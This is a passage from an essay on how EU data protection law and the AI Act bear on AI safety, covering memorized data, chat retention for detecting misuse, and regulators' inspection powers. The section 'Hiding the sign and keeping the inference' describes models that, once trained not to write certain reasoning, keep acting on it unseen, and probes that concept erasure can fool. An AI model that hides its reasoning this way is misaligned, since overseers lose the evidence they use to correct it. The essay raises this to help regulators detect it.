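Not looking for memorized data would be risky for a developer, though. The EDPB's test also considers what outsiders could do, and a developer that has published its weights can't stop others from building the tool. Developers also have to document why they consider a model anonymous, and a developer that hasn't looked will have less evidence to show a regulator. Large general-purpose models almost certainly fail the test already, so for them a better tool would mostly reveal whose data they contain.

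A tool that locates memorized data could help the people concerned, because a developer could use it to answer Anna's request for a copy and to check whether unlearning had worked. At least one developer, Anthropic, has published a method for translating activations into text, even though the descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation. Other companies may have kept similar tools secret for legal reasons, but there is no public evidence of it.

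### Hiding the sign and keeping the inference

A regulator can read a sentence in a reasoning trace much more easily than a pattern of activations. If it finds "The user probably has Crohn's disease" in Anna's trace and orders the company to stop drawing conclusions about users' health without their consent, the company's easiest response may be to train the model not to write such sentences.

In experiments, models trained not to express certain intentions in their written reasoning sometimes kept acting on them without mentioning them. The same could happen with an inference about Anna's health. The model would still choose low-fiber recipes for her, but its written reasoning would no longer show why. Anna would then have no written statement to correct, and the regulator would lose the evidence that is easiest to obtain.

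Concept erasure can cause a similar problem. As the previous section explained, it can stop a linear probe from reading a trait that the model can still use. If the company relied on that probe to monitor its model, the model would appear to have improved.

A regulator could avoid being misled by measuring the model's behavior. Suppose it takes 1,000 conversations that contain strong clues about an illness and reruns each one with the clues replaced by neutral details:

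| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that mention an illness | 300 | 3 |
| Conversations in which the clues change the advice | 280 | 275 |

These invented figures would show that the company had removed the statements but left most of the inferences in place. The test isn't perfect, because some changes in the advice would be harmless. For example, someone who mentions refrigerated injections needs to hear about cool bags, whatever the illness. But the regulator could restrict the comparison to topics where the clues should make no difference, such as salary advice.

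Companies also have little reason to think that hiding an inference makes it lawful. The company processes Anna's data either way, and a trace that omits the real reasons would be a poor defense if she demanded the explanation that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires for important automated decisions. A company worried that staff or hackers might read the traces can restrict access to them or delete them sooner, without training the model to write misleading ones.

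The evidence for this side effect comes from laboratory experiments, and no published order by a data protection authority is known to have caused it. A regulator could still cause this effect by accident if it judged compliance only by what a model writes.

### Keeping conversations to detect misuse

Some misuse is visible only across several chats. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for one part of a plan in each of five chats, 20 days apart. If the company deletes every chat after 30 days, it never has more than two of the five at once, and each might look innocent.

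Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose for processing it requires, with no fixed number of days. A company could argue that it needs a year of chats to catch criminals who act over many months, but the same argument would justify keeping everyone's medical questions for a year.

One compromise is to delete most chats quickly and keep only suspicious ones for longer. This protects most users, but the company would still keep many innocent chats. Suppose that 10 in a million chats involve serious misuse, and that a detector catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would flag about 1,000 innocent chats in every million, so fewer than 1% of the chats kept would involve misuse. A question from Anna about taking needles through airport security could easily be one of the innocent chats kept. Human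 reviewers could clear most of these chats, but they would have to read them first.

Other legal duties can prevent deletion, as a copyright case in the United States shows. OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. The *New York Times* and other publishers, which were suing it for copyright infringement, argued that this destroyed evidence. On May 13, 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, but not the versions for large companies and universities. The court rejected OpenAI's objection that the order overrode its users' privacy choices.

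In October 2025, the court ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve chat logs, effective September 26. OpenAI could resume deleting new chats, but it had to keep the logs it had already preserved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had flagged. The court also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

We can learn little from the case about monitoring for misuse, because the publishers wanted evidence of copyright infringement. But it does show a danger of long retention, since chats that a company keeps for one purpose can end up in a lawsuit about something else. An American court order also isn't enough to justify keeping Europeans' chats, because the GDPR's "legal obligation" basis for processing covers only obligations under EU or member state law. The company would need another basis, such as legitimate interest.

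The GDPR leaves room for monitoring. Its preamble recognizes network security and fraud prevention as legitimate interests. The EDPB (2026) reported that consultation respondents welcomed its view that legitimate interest can cover voluntary investigations to detect illegal content. That guidance concerns the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so it applies to chatbots mainly by analogy. The company would still have to meet the other conditions for legitimate interest and find an exception for sensitive data.

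Other laws may require some monitoring. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will generally have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless data protection law or another law says otherwise. The AI Act now also bans certain systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The European Parliament and Council list abuse detection among the safeguards a developer could use to avoid the ban. They add that companies must fully comply with privacy law when they follow up and report misuse, but they do not say how long companies may keep the logs needed to do so.

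Storage limits restrict how far back a company can look, but there is less evidence on how much misuse they cause it to miss. A company could estimate this by rerunning its detectors on older flagged cases and counting how many it would have missed with only 30 days, 90 days or a year of logs. The results would also help it justify the retention period it chose.

### Powers to inspect

Data protection law can make some oversight harder, but it also requires companies to examine their own systems and lets regulators check the results. A company must carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. It has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, assess the risks and list its safeguards. If a high risk would remain, the company has to consult the regulator first. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between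 the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that very large online platforms and search engines will probably have to carry out such an assessment if they identify systemic risks in their services.

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, regulators can check a company's findings themselves. They can demand information, carry out audits, enter premises and inspect equipment. They can also get access to all personal data and other information they need for their work, which could include training data, test results, reasoning traces and a model's weights.

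A regulator might be able to demand a model's weights without first proving that they contain personal data, for example to check how a company had used people's posts in training. Even under Hamburg's view that weights contain no personal data, the regulator could investigate the training and whatever a chatbot writes about people. But if the law covered fewer of a developer's activities, the regulator would have fewer reasons to investigate. Narrowing the law to make safety research easier could therefore weaken one of the tools for checking that research.

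These powers are especially useful before a model's release. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but this work must comply with other EU law (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That includes the GDPR, which applies as soon as a developer collects personal data. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, apart from a few specific rules such as Article 4a, so a company can't use a duty under one law as a general excuse for ignoring the other.

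The AI Office, part of the European Commission, also supervises general-purpose models after release. It can ask developers for documents and, in some cases, evaluate their models itself. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and that it sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

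Data protection authorities have already changed what some developers do. Some promised not to train on private messages after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns with them, and the Commission says it will take further action where necessary to ensure that they keep those promises. Jameson's *Mind the gap* reports that Britain's Information Commission secured commitments from the largest model developers and published what it expects of them. These documented results concern how companies use personal data. They do not show that a data protection authority could detect a deceptive model, which might require different expertise.

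Cooperation between regulators could help, but the rules for it are incomplete. Suppose the AI Office tests a model for dangerous abilities and happens to extract Anna's diagnosis. It should be able to alert the data protection authority, but the EDPB does not think the law is clear enough about when regulators may exchange such information. In July 2026 the EDPB called for a clear legal basis, as AZOP's *DMA and GDPR* notes, and in November it wrote to the Commission about the problem. On December 2 it published its *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements*, which can settle procedures but can't give regulators a legal power they lack.

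### The missing guidelines

The EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS expected them later that year. In March, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the EDPB and the Commission would not wait for lawmakers to finish amending the two laws, and that a draft for public consultation would follow in the coming months. When Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) said a draft could still come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

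Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Even if a draft came out that month, the public consultation would probably push the final version into 2027.

The guidelines could resolve several of these conflicts without a new law. They could specify whether an outside auditor may handle data under Article 4a, how long a company may keep chats to look for misuse, and when a safety team may run probes on real conversations. The last question is the hardest if those conversations include health data, because guidelines can clarify existing exceptions but cannot add one for safety research.
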